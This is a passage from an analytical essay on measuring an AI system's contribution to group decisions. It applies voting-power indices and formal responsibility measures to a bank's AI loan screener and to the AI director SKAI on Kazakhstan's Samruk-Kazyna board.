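If all eight attend, a proposal needs five votes. SKAI is pivotal when exactly four of the other seven vote in favour, which happens in 35 of their 128 possible voting patterns. Its Penrose measure is therefore 35/128, or about 0.27. With seven members it was 20/64, or about 0.31. With nine it would be 70/256, the same as with eight. SKAI's normalised Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices are both 1/8 on a board of eight. Its power to prevent a decision is 35/93, or about 0.38, which is higher than its Penrose measure because a 4–4 tie defeats a proposal.

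This assumes that nobody breaks ties. The law allows a company's charter to give the chair a casting vote. If the fund's charter does so, SKAI's Penrose measure falls to 30/128, or about 0.23, while the chair's rises to 70/128, or about 0.55. Without a casting vote, SKAI has the same measured power as the chair, who is Kazakhstan's prime minister. That correctly describes equal votes under majority rule, but few people would say the two have equal influence in that boardroom.

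It is also uncertain whether SKAI can lawfully hold the seat. Under the Law on Joint Stock Companies, only an individual may be a director. Ospanov (2025) reports in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* that the fund, answering an association of minority shareholders, cited a special law under which the fund's shareholder elects its directors. He objects that this provision specifies who elects directors but not who is eligible, and that the general law applies to anything the special one does not cover. According to TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*, the financial regulator took the same view in a January 2026 reply to the association, writing that a director must be a natural person and that the rule binds all joint-stock companies, including state-owned ones. The reply is the regulator's interpretation of the law, not a court ruling,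 and the fund's list still shows SKAI beside the director who joined in April.

If SKAI's vote doesn't count, its voting power is zero, and each of the other seven members has a Penrose measure of 0.31 instead of 0.27. Absentee ballots, which the board used for 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025, also raise a practical problem. Ospanov asks who would sign SKAI's ballot and whether it would count towards the quorum. The law forbids directors to delegate their functions. If an employee decides what goes on the ballot, part of the vote's causal contribution belongs to that employee.

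Published accounts give little detail about how SKAI has voted. The annual report records that SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held after its election. In BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026), the fund's managing director for digitalisation says that SKAI gave an opinion on every item and voted "for" on practically all of them, as the other members did. The government's account of the first meeting, Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), says that SKAI presented procurement figures but doesn't mention a vote. None of these accounts gives the vote count for any item. If the directors were as united as the fund's official suggests, SKAI was probably never pivotal, regardless of its formal voting power.

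### Contribution after the vote

A power measure describes a voting procedure before anyone votes. In 2008, Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proposed a "degree of causation" for single events that have already happened, such as the rejection of one applicant. In *A Note on Measuring Voters' Responsibility* (2008), Felsenthal and Machover accept Braham and van Hees's reasoning about causes but reject their formula.

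Two proposals, one by Braham and van Hees and the other by Felsenthal and Machover, start from the NESS test and count the coalitions in which a member's vote is pivotal. According to Felsenthal and Machover, Braham and van Hees then divide each member's count by the total for all members, which gives the normalised Banzhaf index. Felsenthal and Machover instead divide each member's count by the number of winning coalitions, which gives Coleman's power to prevent action, and they assign 0 to anyone who voted against the outcome.

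When the loan panel refuses a loan 3–0 under majority rule, Braham and van Hees's relative degree is 1/3 for each member, and Felsenthal and Machover's absolute measure is 1/2. If the bank's rule had required all three rejections, the relative degree would still be 1/3, but the absolute measure would be 1. Any one member could then have saved the loan, which no member could do alone under majority rule. A measure of contribution should reflect that difference, but the relative degree cannot, because it always gives three identical members a third each.

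Felsenthal and Machover also show that a voter's relative share can fall when she casts more votes. In their example, a proposal needs 11 votes. One shareholder has 6, another has 5, and five more have 1 each. All vote in favour, and the largest shareholder's relative degree is 11/23, or about 0.478. If she had first bought one of the single shares and cast 7 votes for the same proposal, her degree would have been 17/36, or about 0.472.

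The largest shareholder's share of the total falls because the other voters' absolute measures rise. Her own stays at 1, because the proposal cannot pass without her in either case. After the purchase, the four remaining small shareholders need one fewer ally to replace the 5-vote holder, so their absolute measures rise from 1/33 to 1/17 each. Felsenthal and Machover point out that a river polluter could reduce its fine in this way by taking over a smaller polluter and dumping both firms' toxins.

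Relative shares are useful despite the paradox. An authority dividing a fixed fine needs numbers that add up to the whole fine. Felsenthal and Machover accept the relative degree for that purpose, but they object to treating the share as the basic quantity. A court that knows only that M's share was 1/3 can't tell whether M could have prevented the refusal.

### Is a "no" vote an act?

The absolute measure has its own difficulty, which is deciding which coalitions to count. Felsenthal and Machover illustrate it with six voters, a to f. A proposal passes if a supports it along with b and c, b and d, or e and f. Everyone except f votes in favour, so the proposal passes.

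Voter e's support would have mattered only in combination with f's, and f voted against. If we count coalitions that include f, e is pivotal in 5 of the 17 winning coalitions, so e's contribution is 5/17. If we count only coalitions among the five people who voted in favour, e is never pivotal and contributes 0.

The choice depends on whether a "no" vote is an act. To give c any credit, we must imagine that d had voted no. If voting no is as much an act as voting yes, imagining that f had voted yes is no stranger, and 5/17 is the better answer. If "no" is merely the default, as when an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, giving e credit means supposing that f did something f never did. Felsenthal and Machover compare this to a man who eats poisoned mushrooms and drinks wine that his killer forgot to poison. Drinking the wine was not a cause of his death, even though it would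 have killed him had it been poisoned.

They end up favouring the narrower count for another reason. A voter who could have stopped the proposal should not score below one who could not, but the wider count allows this. Suppose a, b, e and f vote in favour and c and d vote against. Then e is pivotal and b is not, yet the wider count gives b 9/17 and e only 5/17. The narrower count gives e 1 and b 0.

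The loan panel example supports the same choice. The wider count gives M a value of 1/2 in both a 2–1 refusal with B dissenting and a 3–0 refusal, because the only actual vote it uses is M's vote to reject. The narrower count gives M a value of 1 in the 2–1 refusal and 1/2 in the 3–0 refusal.

Those values are also Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility for the panel, but the two measures differ in larger groups. In the 11–0 election, the absolute measure is about 0.25 and the degree of responsibility is 1/6. In the 1001–0 vote, they are about 0.025 and 1/501. The absolute measure falls more slowly as the group grows because Felsenthal and Machover count how many of the winning combinations make a vote pivotal, and many of those combinations are close results.

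If SKAI and six other directors all voted for a proposal, SKAI's vote would fail the but-for test. Its relative degree of causation would be 1/7, its degree of responsibility 1/4, and its absolute contribution 20/64, or about 0.31. In a press release, a company could describe any of these figures as SKAI's contribution to the decision.

### Equal shares, opposite roles

In a group of two, shares that add up to 1 hide what each member can decide alone. Suppose M and A read every file independently, and the bank keeps the chain's rule that a loan needs a pass from both. Either agent can then refuse a loan alone, but neither can approve one without the other.

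When both agents reject the file, neither rejection meets the but-for test, because either one would have sufficed. When both pass it, each pass meets the test, because both are needed. The Shapley-Shubik index is still 1/2 for each agent in both cases. The first agent in the order is pivotal when either suffices, and the last is pivotal when both are needed, so each agent is pivotal in one of the two possible orders.

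| M's result | Either suffices, and both reject | Both needed, and both pass |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | fails | passes |
| Shapley-Shubik index | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Normalised Banzhaf index | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Penrose measure | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Coleman's power to prevent action | 1/3 | 1 |

Changing the formula for the shares wouldn't help. Kurz notes that the Shapley-Shubik and normalised Banzhaf indices add up to 1 and give interchangeable members the same value, so in a group of two interchangeable members each must get 1/2. The Penrose measure's values don't have to add up to 1, but it treats the two possible outcomes alike. M is pivotal when A passes the file, whether the outcome is a refusal or a loan.

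Coleman's measure separates the two cases because it takes the outcome as given. M and A can produce a refusal in three ways, and M alone could have prevented only the one in which A passed the file. They produce a loan only when both pass the file, so M could always have prevented a loan.

The AI system M can have a share of one half both in a pair where it is a spare and in a pair where it is indispensable. The figure may be a fair way to divide a bonus or a bill between two contributors, but it doesn't help a bank decide whether it could do without one of them.

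### When the officers see or expect M's vote

Both the Penrose measure and Coleman's assume that all voting patterns are equally likely. Felsenthal and Machover call their measure a benchmark and defend the assumption as the right one for someone who knows only the rule and the actual votes, but a bank usually knows more.

In the panel, M is pivotal exactly when A and B disagree. The Penrose measure of 1/2 therefore rests on the assumption that the officers disagree on half of all files. If they disagree on one file in ten, M is pivotal one time in ten. Because the panel's members vote without seeing one another's votes, the bank can find out from its records how often the officers disagree.

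Agreement among the other voters can make the actual chance that an AI system's vote is pivotal very small. If each of the other seven directors on SKAI's board independently supported 95 percent of proposals, SKAI would be pivotal on about one proposal in 280, instead of more than one in four.

The advice procedure creates a worse problem, because M's recommendation can produce the agreement. Suppose each officer independently follows M's recommendation with probability c and otherwise votes by tossing a coin, and M votes as it recommends. We can then calculate how often M's vote is pivotal with the officers' votes held fixed, and how often the result would change if M had recommended the opposite and the officers who follow it had switched their votes too.

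| Chance that an officer follows M | M's vote is pivotal, with the officers' votes fixed | Opposite recommendation changes the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The middle column is (1 − c²)/2, and the last is 1 − (1 − c)²/2. They agree only when the officers ignore M. As the officers follow M more closely, M's vote is pivotal less often, because they split less often, while M's recommendation comes closer to deciding every case. The Penrose measure stays at 1/2 in every row because the voting rule never changes, so it overstates the importance of M's vote and understates that of its advice.

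Officers who follow M rarely do so independently of the file, so the exact values are only illustrative. But the divergence appears whatever the values, as long as M's recommendation pushes both officers in the same direction. SKAI's 0.27 has the same limitation. The government says the system can generate recommendations on each agenda item, and the calculation leaves out any influence these have on other directors.

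Officers can also react to a vote they haven't seen. Suppose B knows that M rejects nearly every applicant with a short credit history, considers this unfair, and approves those applicants to compensate. If A rejects them, the officers split and M is pivotal on every such file. Reversing M's vote on one of these files would not change B's vote, because B never saw M's. But if the bank installed a more lenient system and told the officers, B might stop compensating. The figure for single files under the old system would then poorly predict the effect of replacing it.

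The Shapley-Shubik index does not resolve these difficulties for the advice procedure, because it requires a random voting order and M always goes first. Kurz describes a reading in which a clerk calls the members in random order, and the index is the probability that a given member's vote settles the outcome. The result is the same whether members tend to vote yes or no, and it also holds under some kinds of correlation between their votes. But in a roll call where M always votes first, M would score 0 even if both officers copied it every time, because one vote can never settle a panel of three under the rule.

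## How is a contribution traced through a decision made in stages?

In the advice procedure, suppose M recommends refusing an application, both officers follow the recommendation, and the panel refuses 3–0. If we change only M's vote, two rejections remain and the bank still refuses. If we change M's recommendation and let the officers react, all three vote to approve and the applicant gets her loan.

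The direct effect of a choice is how much the outcome changes when that choice changes and the other agents' choices are held fixed. The total effect is how much the outcome changes when the other agents can react. In this refusal, M's direct effect is zero, but its total effect is the difference between a refusal and a loan. The applicant needs the direct effect to learn whether M's vote itself caused the refusal, and the total effect to learn whether M caused it, including through its influence on the other agents.

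The total effect can be smaller than the direct effect. In the earlier case of preemption in the chain, M stops a file that A would also have rejected. M's direct effect is the whole difference between a refusal and a loan, but its total effect is zero, because A would have rejected the file if M had passed it. The total effect therefore misses M's contribution when M acts before another cause could, just as the direct effect misses what M contributes through its advice.

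We can also measure the part of an effect that passes through chosen agents, called an agent-specific effect. To find the effect of M's recommendation through officer A, we let A vote as A would have voted on the opposite advice and keep M's and B's votes as they were. In the 3–0 refusal, M and B still reject, so the effect through A alone is zero. The same is true of B. But if both officers vote as they would have on the opposite advice, only M rejects and the outcome changes, so the effect through both together is the whole outcome.

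Real officers follow advice only some of the time. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that each officer follows M with probability 0.8 and otherwise tosses a coin, and that M recommends refusal.

| What changes when M's recommendation is reversed | Chance that the result changes |
|---|---|
| M's own vote only (direct effect) | 0.18 |
| A's reaction only | 0.08 |
| B's reaction only | 0.08 |
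| Both officers' reactions, but not M's own vote | 0.80 |
| Everything (total effect) | 0.98 |

In this example, the direct effect and the effect through both officers add up to the total. The separate effects through A and B add up to only 0.16, because one officer's switch rarely changes the decision while M and the other officer still reject. A bank that measured M's influence on each officer separately and added the results would miss most of that influence.

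### The officer who could have overridden M

Suppose M passes a bad application in the chain and A passes it too. A's pass meets the but-for test because a rejection by A would have overridden M and stopped the loan. M's pass also meets the test, and neither agent's contribution reduces the other's. The result is the same if A only left the file alone. Heitzig and Hiller count every form of doing nothing among an agent's possible actions and judge it only by its consequences.

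In the advice procedure, the two officers could have overridden M only by both approving, since one approval would have left two rejections. If we look only at the votes, nobody on the panel passes the but-for test. This is a responsibility gap, and *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023) sets out a hierarchy of such gaps for decisions that agents make in turn.

A person's measured contribution, like a machine's, depends on the baseline. Suppose A signs everything that M passes. A's signature was decisive for every loan the bank granted if the baseline is a rejection, but A's presence changed nothing if the baseline is an automatic stamp. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a bank that cites the first as evidence of human control should also report the second.

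A recommendation can have an effect even when the officers override it. If A and B distrust M so much that they approve an applicant because M recommended refusal, M's recommendation helped cause the loan.

### Decision trees

A decision tree shows the stages of a decision in order and records what each agent knew when its turn came. In the chain, M's node has two branches. Rejecting leads straight to a refusal, and passing leads to A's node, which branches into a refusal and a loan.

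Some nodes stand for chance events with known probabilities. At others, which Heitzig and Hiller call ambiguity nodes, we know the possibilities but have no good grounds for giving them probabilities. If an agent can't tell two of its nodes apart, we link them. In the panel's tree, M votes first, and we link all of A's nodes together and all of B's together because neither officer can see the other votes. We get the advice procedure by removing the links between nodes that follow a recommendation to approve and nodes that follow a recommendation to reject.

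Heitzig and Hiller's measures score a choice by how much it raised the probability of an undesirable outcome. They treat other people's free choices as ambiguity, so that nobody can escape responsibility by claiming that the others would probably have behaved badly anyway. Without probabilities for those choices, the outcome has no single probability, and they propose four ways to make the comparison:

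- The guarantee measure is the rise in the lowest probability that the outcome could still have if everyone acted as well as possible from then on.
- The worst-case measure is the rise in the lowest probability that the agent could secure if everyone else did their worst.
- The risk measure looks at every scenario, meaning every combination of other people's choices and unknown facts. In each, it compares the best result the agent could reach before and after the choice, and it takes the largest loss.
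- The negligence measure is the risk of the choice minus the smallest risk that the agent could have taken.

In symbols, let ω(v, z) be the lowest probability of the bad outcome that the agent can still reach from node v in scenario z. The risk of action a is then

risk(a) = the maximum, over all z, of ω(after a, z) − ω(v, z).

A group's score for an outcome is the sum over all the choices that its members made on the way there. Applied to the loan example, the four measures give these results:

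| Choice | Guarantee | Worst case | Risk | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M stops a good application in the chain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| M passes a bad application, which A also passes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A passes that bad application | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| M votes against a good application in a 3–0 panel refusal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

M's worst-case score for stopping a good application is 0 because A might have rejected it anyway. Its guarantee score for passing a bad one is 0 because A might still have rejected it. A, who had the last chance to override, scores 1 on every measure. Heitzig and Hiller find the same pattern when a group orders a member to do something the member would not otherwise do. Only the member is responsible under the guarantee measure, but the group is also responsible under the other three, which Heitzig and Hiller consider closer to the general intuition.

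They also discuss a case with the panel's structure, in which three walkers lift a fallen tree off a jogger. Two would have been enough, and none can see whether the others are really lifting. The guarantee and worst-case measures assign responsibility for the rescue to each pair of walkers, but not to any single walker. The risk and negligence measures assign it to each single walker as well. Their scores for a vote in a two-option election don't depend on how the others actually voted, so M's score would be the same in a 2–1 refusal.

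### Hesitation and rock-throwing

Because scores add up along the path, an agent who fails repeatedly can score more than 1. In one of Heitzig and Hiller's examples, an agent can rescue a stranger now or hesitate, in which case a second chance comes with some probability, say 0.7. Hesitating raises the lowest reachable probability of death from 0 to 0.3, so the agent scores 0.3 on all four measures, even if the second chance comes and the rescue succeeds. If the agent also lets the second chance pass, that adds 1, for a total of 1.3.

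The example suits decisions in stages because it gives a score to a delay that turned out to be harmless. But a score of 1.3 is hard to interpret as a probability. Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, replace the sum with

1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ),

where each r is the score for one choice. Hesitating and then failing now scores 1. In their own example, the operator of a machine twice ignores a warning, each time with a 90 percent chance of disaster, before repairing it. The first choice scores 0.9, the second adds 0.9 of what remains, and the total is 0.99. The repair doesn't reduce it. They prove that no other rule for combining scores satisfies four conditions: the total is linear in each score, the order of choices and the identity of agents don't matter, a score of 0 changes nothing, and a score of 1 makes the total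 1.

In the rock-throwing example, two people each throw a stone at a window without seeing what the other does. Heitzig and Hiller report that the guarantee measure assigns full responsibility for a throw even if the window would have shattered anyway, but none for firing a gun that turns out to be empty. The worst-case measure does the reverse. The risk and negligence measures assign full responsibility in both cases, which fits Heitzig and Hiller's view that luck should not lower the score.

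However, the guarantee measure's result depends on the order of the throws in the tree. If the other stone comes first, the window is already certain to break, and the formula gives the second throw a score of 0. Neither person saw the other throw, so the order in the tree should not matter. Heitzig and Hiller count this kind of dependence against both the guarantee and the worst-case measures.

### Properties that no measure has all at once

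Heitzig and Hiller compare their measures on a list of desirable properties. Each property holds for at least one measure, but no measure has them all. One property is that some group should bear some responsibility when nothing was uncertain and the outcome was avoidable. Another is that every group should be able to keep its own score at 0.

The risk measure has the first property but not the second. In their example, humanity must choose whether to heat the Earth without knowing whether it faces warming or an ice age. Either choice could be wrong, so each scores 1. The negligence measure subtracts this unavoidable risk, but it can then leave nobody responsible for an avoidable outcome. The guarantee measure has both properties, but its result depends on the order in which the modeller draws simultaneous choices.

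The same example applies to an officer who can't tell whether M's recommendation is mistaken. On the worst-case measure, an agent who has to guess and guesses wrong scores 0. An agent who could have found out first but chose not to scores 1, even if the guess turns out to be right. So an officer who could have opened the full file but accepted M's recommendation without doing so would be responsible for remaining ignorant.

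Hiller and colleagues show that part of the difficulty is unavoidable. They consider three conditions on the score for a single choice:

1. If an agent can't tell two situations apart, the same action gets the same score in both.
2. An action that certainly avoids the bad outcome, when every alternative certainly leads to it, scores 0.
3. An action that certainly leads to the bad outcome, when every alternative certainly avoids it, scores 1.

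Suppose two autonomous vehicles approach each other and avoid a crash only if both move to their own right or both to their own left. If the second vehicle moves right, that action must score 0 if the first also moved right, because it avoids the crash, and 1 if the first moved left, because it causes the crash. But the second vehicle doesn't know which way the first moved, so moving right must have the same score in both situations. No measure can meet all three conditions. Hiller and colleagues would still require the same score in situations the agent can't distinguish, but apply the other two conditions only when the agent knows what its action will lead to, since responsibility shouldn't depend on facts the agent doesn't know.

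Their example of a car approaching a deer shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Swerving avoids the deer with probability p. Driving straight on hits it unless it moves, and nobody can put a probability on that. With p = 0.4, swerving scores 0.6 on the guarantee measure and driving on scores 0, because the deer might move. On the risk measure, swerving scores 0.6 and driving on scores 0.4. On the negligence measure, swerving scores 0.2 and driving on scores 0. A car trained to minimise the guarantee score would therefore drive straight on and rely on the deer moving.

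This approach handles advice poorly. Heitzig and Hiller conclude that answering a poll before an election carries no responsibility on any of their measures, and they extend this to all "cheap talk" before a vote. By that reasoning, M's recommendation in the 3–0 refusal also carries no responsibility, although its total effect was the whole outcome.

Taken literally, Heitzig and Hiller's formula for risk seems to give a different answer. It must cover the scenario in which both officers copy M, where a recommendation to refuse raises the lowest reachable probability of refusal from 0 to 1. That recommendation therefore has a risk of 1. The formula must also cover officers who do the opposite of what M recommends, so a recommendation to approve has a risk of 1 too, and the negligence score for both recommendations is 0. None of these scores helps a bank that knows its officers follow M on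 four files in five, because measuring the effect of advice requires probabilities for how people respond to it. Heitzig and Hiller deliberately leave these probabilities out because their aim is to assign moral responsibility.

### Blame for lost performance

A bank usually knows something about how its officers behave, and it cares about results over many files. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, start from there. In their model, agents with a common goal act step by step, and each has a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in every situation. J is the total reward that a set of policies is expected to earn, with later rewards counting for less. The loss to be explained is

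Δ = J(best possible policies) − J(actual policies).

For any group S, Δ_S is how much the agents would gain if S switched to its best policies and everyone else carried on as before.

Suppose the panel refuses a good application 3–0, which costs the bank one unit. No single member could have recovered it by voting differently, but any two could have. Four of the methods that Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic study then divide the loss as follows:

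| Method | Blame for each member | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution: what the member could have recovered alone | 0 | 0 |
| Max-efficient rationality: as much blame as possible, but no group gets more than it could have recovered | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index, in its unnormalised form | 1/2 | 3/2 |

The Banzhaf index assigns more blame than there was loss. Max-efficient rationality never does, but here it accounts for none of the loss. Marginal contribution can also assign too much blame. In a 2–1 refusal of the same application, each rejecting member could have recovered the whole unit of loss alone, so their blame adds up to 2, twice the loss.

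The blame that the Shapley value assigns to agents always adds up to the whole loss. Agents who contribute equally get equal blame, and an agent's blame never falls when its marginal contributions to the loss rise. Triantafyllou and colleagues restate a known result that no other method has all three properties. The Shapley value also gives no blame to an agent who never contributes to the loss.

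It lacks two other properties. The first, rationality, requires that no group receive more blame than it could have recovered. In the 3–0 refusal, each member gets 1/3 but could have recovered nothing alone. The second, performance monotonicity, requires that an agent not receive more blame for switching to a policy that improves the result while everyone else keeps the same policy.

This can go wrong. Suppose A is supposed to check the files that M passes but doesn't. The bank earns 0 if M is lenient and 1 if M is strict. If A did check, the bank would earn 10 with a lenient M and still only 1 with a strict M. Switching M from lenient to strict therefore improves the actual result from 0 to 1. But it raises M's blame from 0.5 to 4.5, because the bank could no longer earn 10 even if A checked the files. A's blame falls from 9.5 to 4.5. Using these figures to tune M would discourage adapting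 it to the officers the bank actually has.

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a method that avoids both this problem and excessive blame, though it leaves part of the loss unassigned. They also require that an agent never receives more blame just because the evaluator is unsure about the agents' policies. They name this condition after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In their simulations, methods that assigned more blame in total were typically less robust to such uncertainty. A bank can only estimate its officers' policies, so it has a practical reason to accept some unassigned blame.

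### Causes of a single outcome

An average loss over many files does not show what caused the applicant's own refusal. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, examine single outcomes. In these processes, each agent sees only part of the situation and acts on what it has seen so far. The paper rewrites them as structural causal models, in which every action depends on the agent's information and a random term.

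To find out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, an analyst can replace that one action and replay the rest of the process with the same random terms. Later agents react to the new information they receive, so comparing the replay with the original outcome gives the action's total effect. If the process involves chance, several causal models can fit the same behaviour but predict different replays, and the choice between them can change which actions count as causes.

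They argue that existing definitions of a cause pay too little attention to why agents act as they do. In their example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee. An assassin poisons the coffee only because he has seen the bodyguard do this, and the man survives. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the antidote caused his survival, because he dies if we hold the poisoning fixed and remove the antidote. But without the antidote, the assassin would not have poisoned the coffee, and the man would have survived anyway.

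The advice procedure has the same weakness. When we hold A's vote at "reject" and reverse M's recommendation, we imagine officer A rejecting an application against advice that A would have followed. The direct effect is well defined, but it may describe a situation that would never happen.

Triantafyllou and colleagues stated two properties that a definition should have in order to respect such dependencies, and proposed a new definition that has both. They also tested older definitions on simulated games of Goofspiel, a card game. In one version, the players took 12 actions in total, and most games had at least 13 actual causes, since a cause can be a combination of actions. In most games, Halpern's definition violated the first property for at least two actions (more than 16 percent) and the second for at least four causes. The but-for test satisfied the second property but violated the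 first for at least three actions (25 percent). Correcting these violations changed the players' degrees of responsibility, and the largest total change ranged from 50 to 112 percent, depending on the method for assigning responsibility.

The changes can therefore be large, but the test counts violations of properties that its own authors proposed. A defender of Halpern's definition could reject those properties and keep the original scores. Still, the experiment shows that the disagreement affects many ordinary plays of a game as well as contrived stories about assassins.

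### Two cars on a snowy road

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, by Mu and Najib, also uses the Shapley value, but applies it to the probability of an outcome. In one example, two autonomous cars approach a junction in the snow and will crash unless at least one of them stops. If a car brakes, it may still fail to stop, with probability 0.2 for the first car and 0.6 for the second. Neither brakes, so they crash.

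To apply the Shapley value, Mu and Najib need a value for every coalition. They define it as the lowest possible probability of a crash when the coalition's members do what they actually did and all other agents do their best to prevent the crash:

- For both cars together, the value is 1, because neither braked.
- For the first car alone, it is 0.6, because the second car brakes and fails with that probability.
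- For the second car alone, it is 0.2.
- For the empty coalition, it is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, because both cars brake and both must fail.

Each car's share is its average contribution over the two orders in which the cars can join:

First car: ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64

Second car: ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The shares add up to 0.88, which is the probability of a crash that the cars could have avoided. The remaining 0.12 is assigned to neither car because it is the risk the road posed even if both were driven carefully. The first car has the larger share because its brakes were more likely to work. If both cars had braked and crashed anyway, each share would be 0.

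Suppose that in the advice procedure M recommends and votes for refusal, and both officers have a policy of copying M. M and A together guarantee a refusal, as do M and B. A and B together do not, because M could recommend approval and they would copy it. M's share is therefore 2/3 and each officer's is 1/6. If the officers had a policy of rejecting the application whatever M recommended, all three shares would be 1/3. The vote is 3–0 in both cases, so the shares differ only because of how the officers would have responded had M recommended approval.

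All these figures assume that agents outside the coalition act to prevent the outcome. Mu and Najib justify this by treating the outcome as one that the agents would, in retrospect, have preferred to avoid. The assumption is demanding. In the loan example, leaving B out of the coalition means assuming that B would do everything possible to prevent the applicant's rejection, even if B has never approved anyone like her. The figures also change if the assumption does. If the second car would never have braked, the first car could have cut the probability of a crash from 1 to 0.2 by braking, a difference of 0.8 rather than 0.64. If the agents outside the coalition tried to cause the crash, every coalition's value would be 1 and both shares would be 0.

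### Shares for the points of choice

Baier and colleagues define two forms of responsibility on decision trees, a yes-or-no notion for coalitions and a numerical degree for individuals. The same kind of calculation can assign shares of responsibility to the points in a process where agents made choices, rather than to the agents themselves. This is useful when one agent acts several times, as M would if it screened an application, recommended a decision and then voted.

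A coalition is then a set of points, and we ask whether changing the choices at those points would have prevented the outcome. The choices at the other points the process passed through stay as they were. But a changed choice can lead to points the process never reached, where there is no actual choice to keep. An optimistic version assumes the choices there would have helped prevent the outcome, while a pessimistic version assumes they would have helped bring it about.

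Suppose M stops a file in the chain, so it never reaches A. In the optimistic version, we assume A would have passed the file, so changing M's choice is enough to get the applicant her loan. M's screening gets a share of 1 and A's review gets 0. In the pessimistic version, we assume A would have rejected the file, so both choices would have to change, and the screening and the review each get 1/2.

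The optimistic version is a better answer for the applicant, who wants to know where her application failed. The pessimistic version is more useful to someone redesigning the chain, because it shows that a more lenient M would not by itself guarantee her the loan. It does so by giving half the contribution to a review that never took place, which may seem odd.

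## How does the question asked change the verdict?

The applicant and the person redesigning the chain are asking different questions about the same stopped file, so they need different answers. Questions about M's contribution can differ in which event they concern, whether that event is a loan or a refusal, what we compare M with, and which step counts as the decision. Changing any of these can change the verdict even when the facts stay the same.

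### Refused, or refused at screening

In the chain, M stops an application because the applicant's credit history is short. If M had passed the file, officer A would have rejected it because the applicant's income is low. This is another case of preemption, and the result of the but-for test depends on how we describe what happened to the applicant.

| Event | If M had passed the file | Did M's rejection make a difference? |
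|---|---|---|
| The bank refuses the loan | A rejects the file, so the bank still refuses | No |
| The bank refuses the loan at screening | The refusal comes later, from A | Yes |
| The bank refuses the loan because of a short credit history | The bank refuses because of low income | Yes |

The last answer depends on A's reason. If A would also have objected to the credit history, M made no difference to whether there was a refusal on that ground, but it still made a difference to whether there was a refusal at screening.

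If the applicant just wants the money, only the first row matters to her. The second matters if she objects that no person ever read her file. The third matters if she plans to apply again, because a letter that mentions only her credit history might lead her to wait two years and then be rejected because of her income.

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) proposes explaining a system's decision by finding inputs that, if changed, would have changed the decision, such as low income in a credit denial. The paper acknowledges that such an explanation doesn't necessarily reveal anything about causes outside the system. In the chain, a longer credit history might have been enough for M to pass the file but not for the applicant to get her loan.

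*When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) describes an accident in which the choice of event also matters. In San Francisco in 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and pushed them into a self-driving taxi run by Cruise. The taxi stopped, then pulled over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. The taxi made a difference to the dragging but not to the first collision.

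Describing an event in enough detail can make almost anything a cause of it, as with the bank's record of split and unanimous refusals. If the event is "the panel refuses 2–1", B's vote to approve passes the but-for test even though B opposed the refusal, because the refusal would otherwise have been unanimous. A detail should therefore be part of the event only if someone has a reason to care about it. The exact tally usually doesn't matter to anyone, but the stage of refusal does if, for example, the bank hears appeals only on files that an officer has read.

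### Loans and refusals

A loan in the chain needs a pass from both M and A. M's pass is therefore pivotal to every loan, but its rejection is pivotal to a refusal only if A would have passed the file.

Imagine 100 applications, and suppose we know how A would have judged the files that M stopped.

| | A passes the file, or would have | A rejects the file, or would have |
|---|---|---|
| M passes the file | 60 | 10 |
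| M stops the file | 10 | 20 |

The bank makes 60 loans and refuses 40. M is pivotal to all 60 loans but to only 10 of the refusals. A is also pivotal to all 60 loans, and to a different 10 refusals. In the other 20 refusals, changing either decision alone would not have changed the outcome.

A risk manager who examines the bank's bad loans will find that every one depended on M. A colleague who handles complaints from rejected applicants will find that M changed the outcome in one of every four refusals. Both are right, but neither finding describes M's part in the bank's lending as a whole.

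The asymmetry comes from the chain's rule, not from M's accuracy. If one pass were enough for a loan, every refusal would depend on both M and A, and many loans would depend on neither.

### Compared with what?

In a 2–1 panel refusal, M and A reject the application and B approves it. If we replace M, hold the officers' votes fixed, and the replacement would have rejected the application with probability q, then the applicant would have got her loan with probability 1 − q. This probability is M's contribution relative to the replacement.

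If the bank removes M altogether, the result depends on its rule for two voters. If it still takes two rejections to refuse a loan, A's single rejection is not enough and the applicant gets her loan. If both officers must approve, A's rejection is enough for the bank to refuse her.

| Baseline | Result without M's actual vote | M's contribution to the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| M votes to approve | Loan | 1 |
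| No M, and a refusal still needs two rejections | Loan | 1 |
| No M, and one rejection is enough | Refusal | 0 |
| A scoring rule that also rejects this applicant | Refusal | 0 |
| A third officer who rejects 3 in 10 such files | Loan with probability 0.7 | 0.7 |

All five rows describe the same vote. "M decided this case" and "M changed nothing" can both be true if each is stated with its baseline.

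Some formal definitions make the baseline explicit. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the counterfactual harm of a decision as the expected gain from making a default decision instead, so the harm can't be calculated until the default is specified. By this definition, refusing a loan applicant does her no harm if the bank's default is to refuse, but could harm her if the default is to lend.

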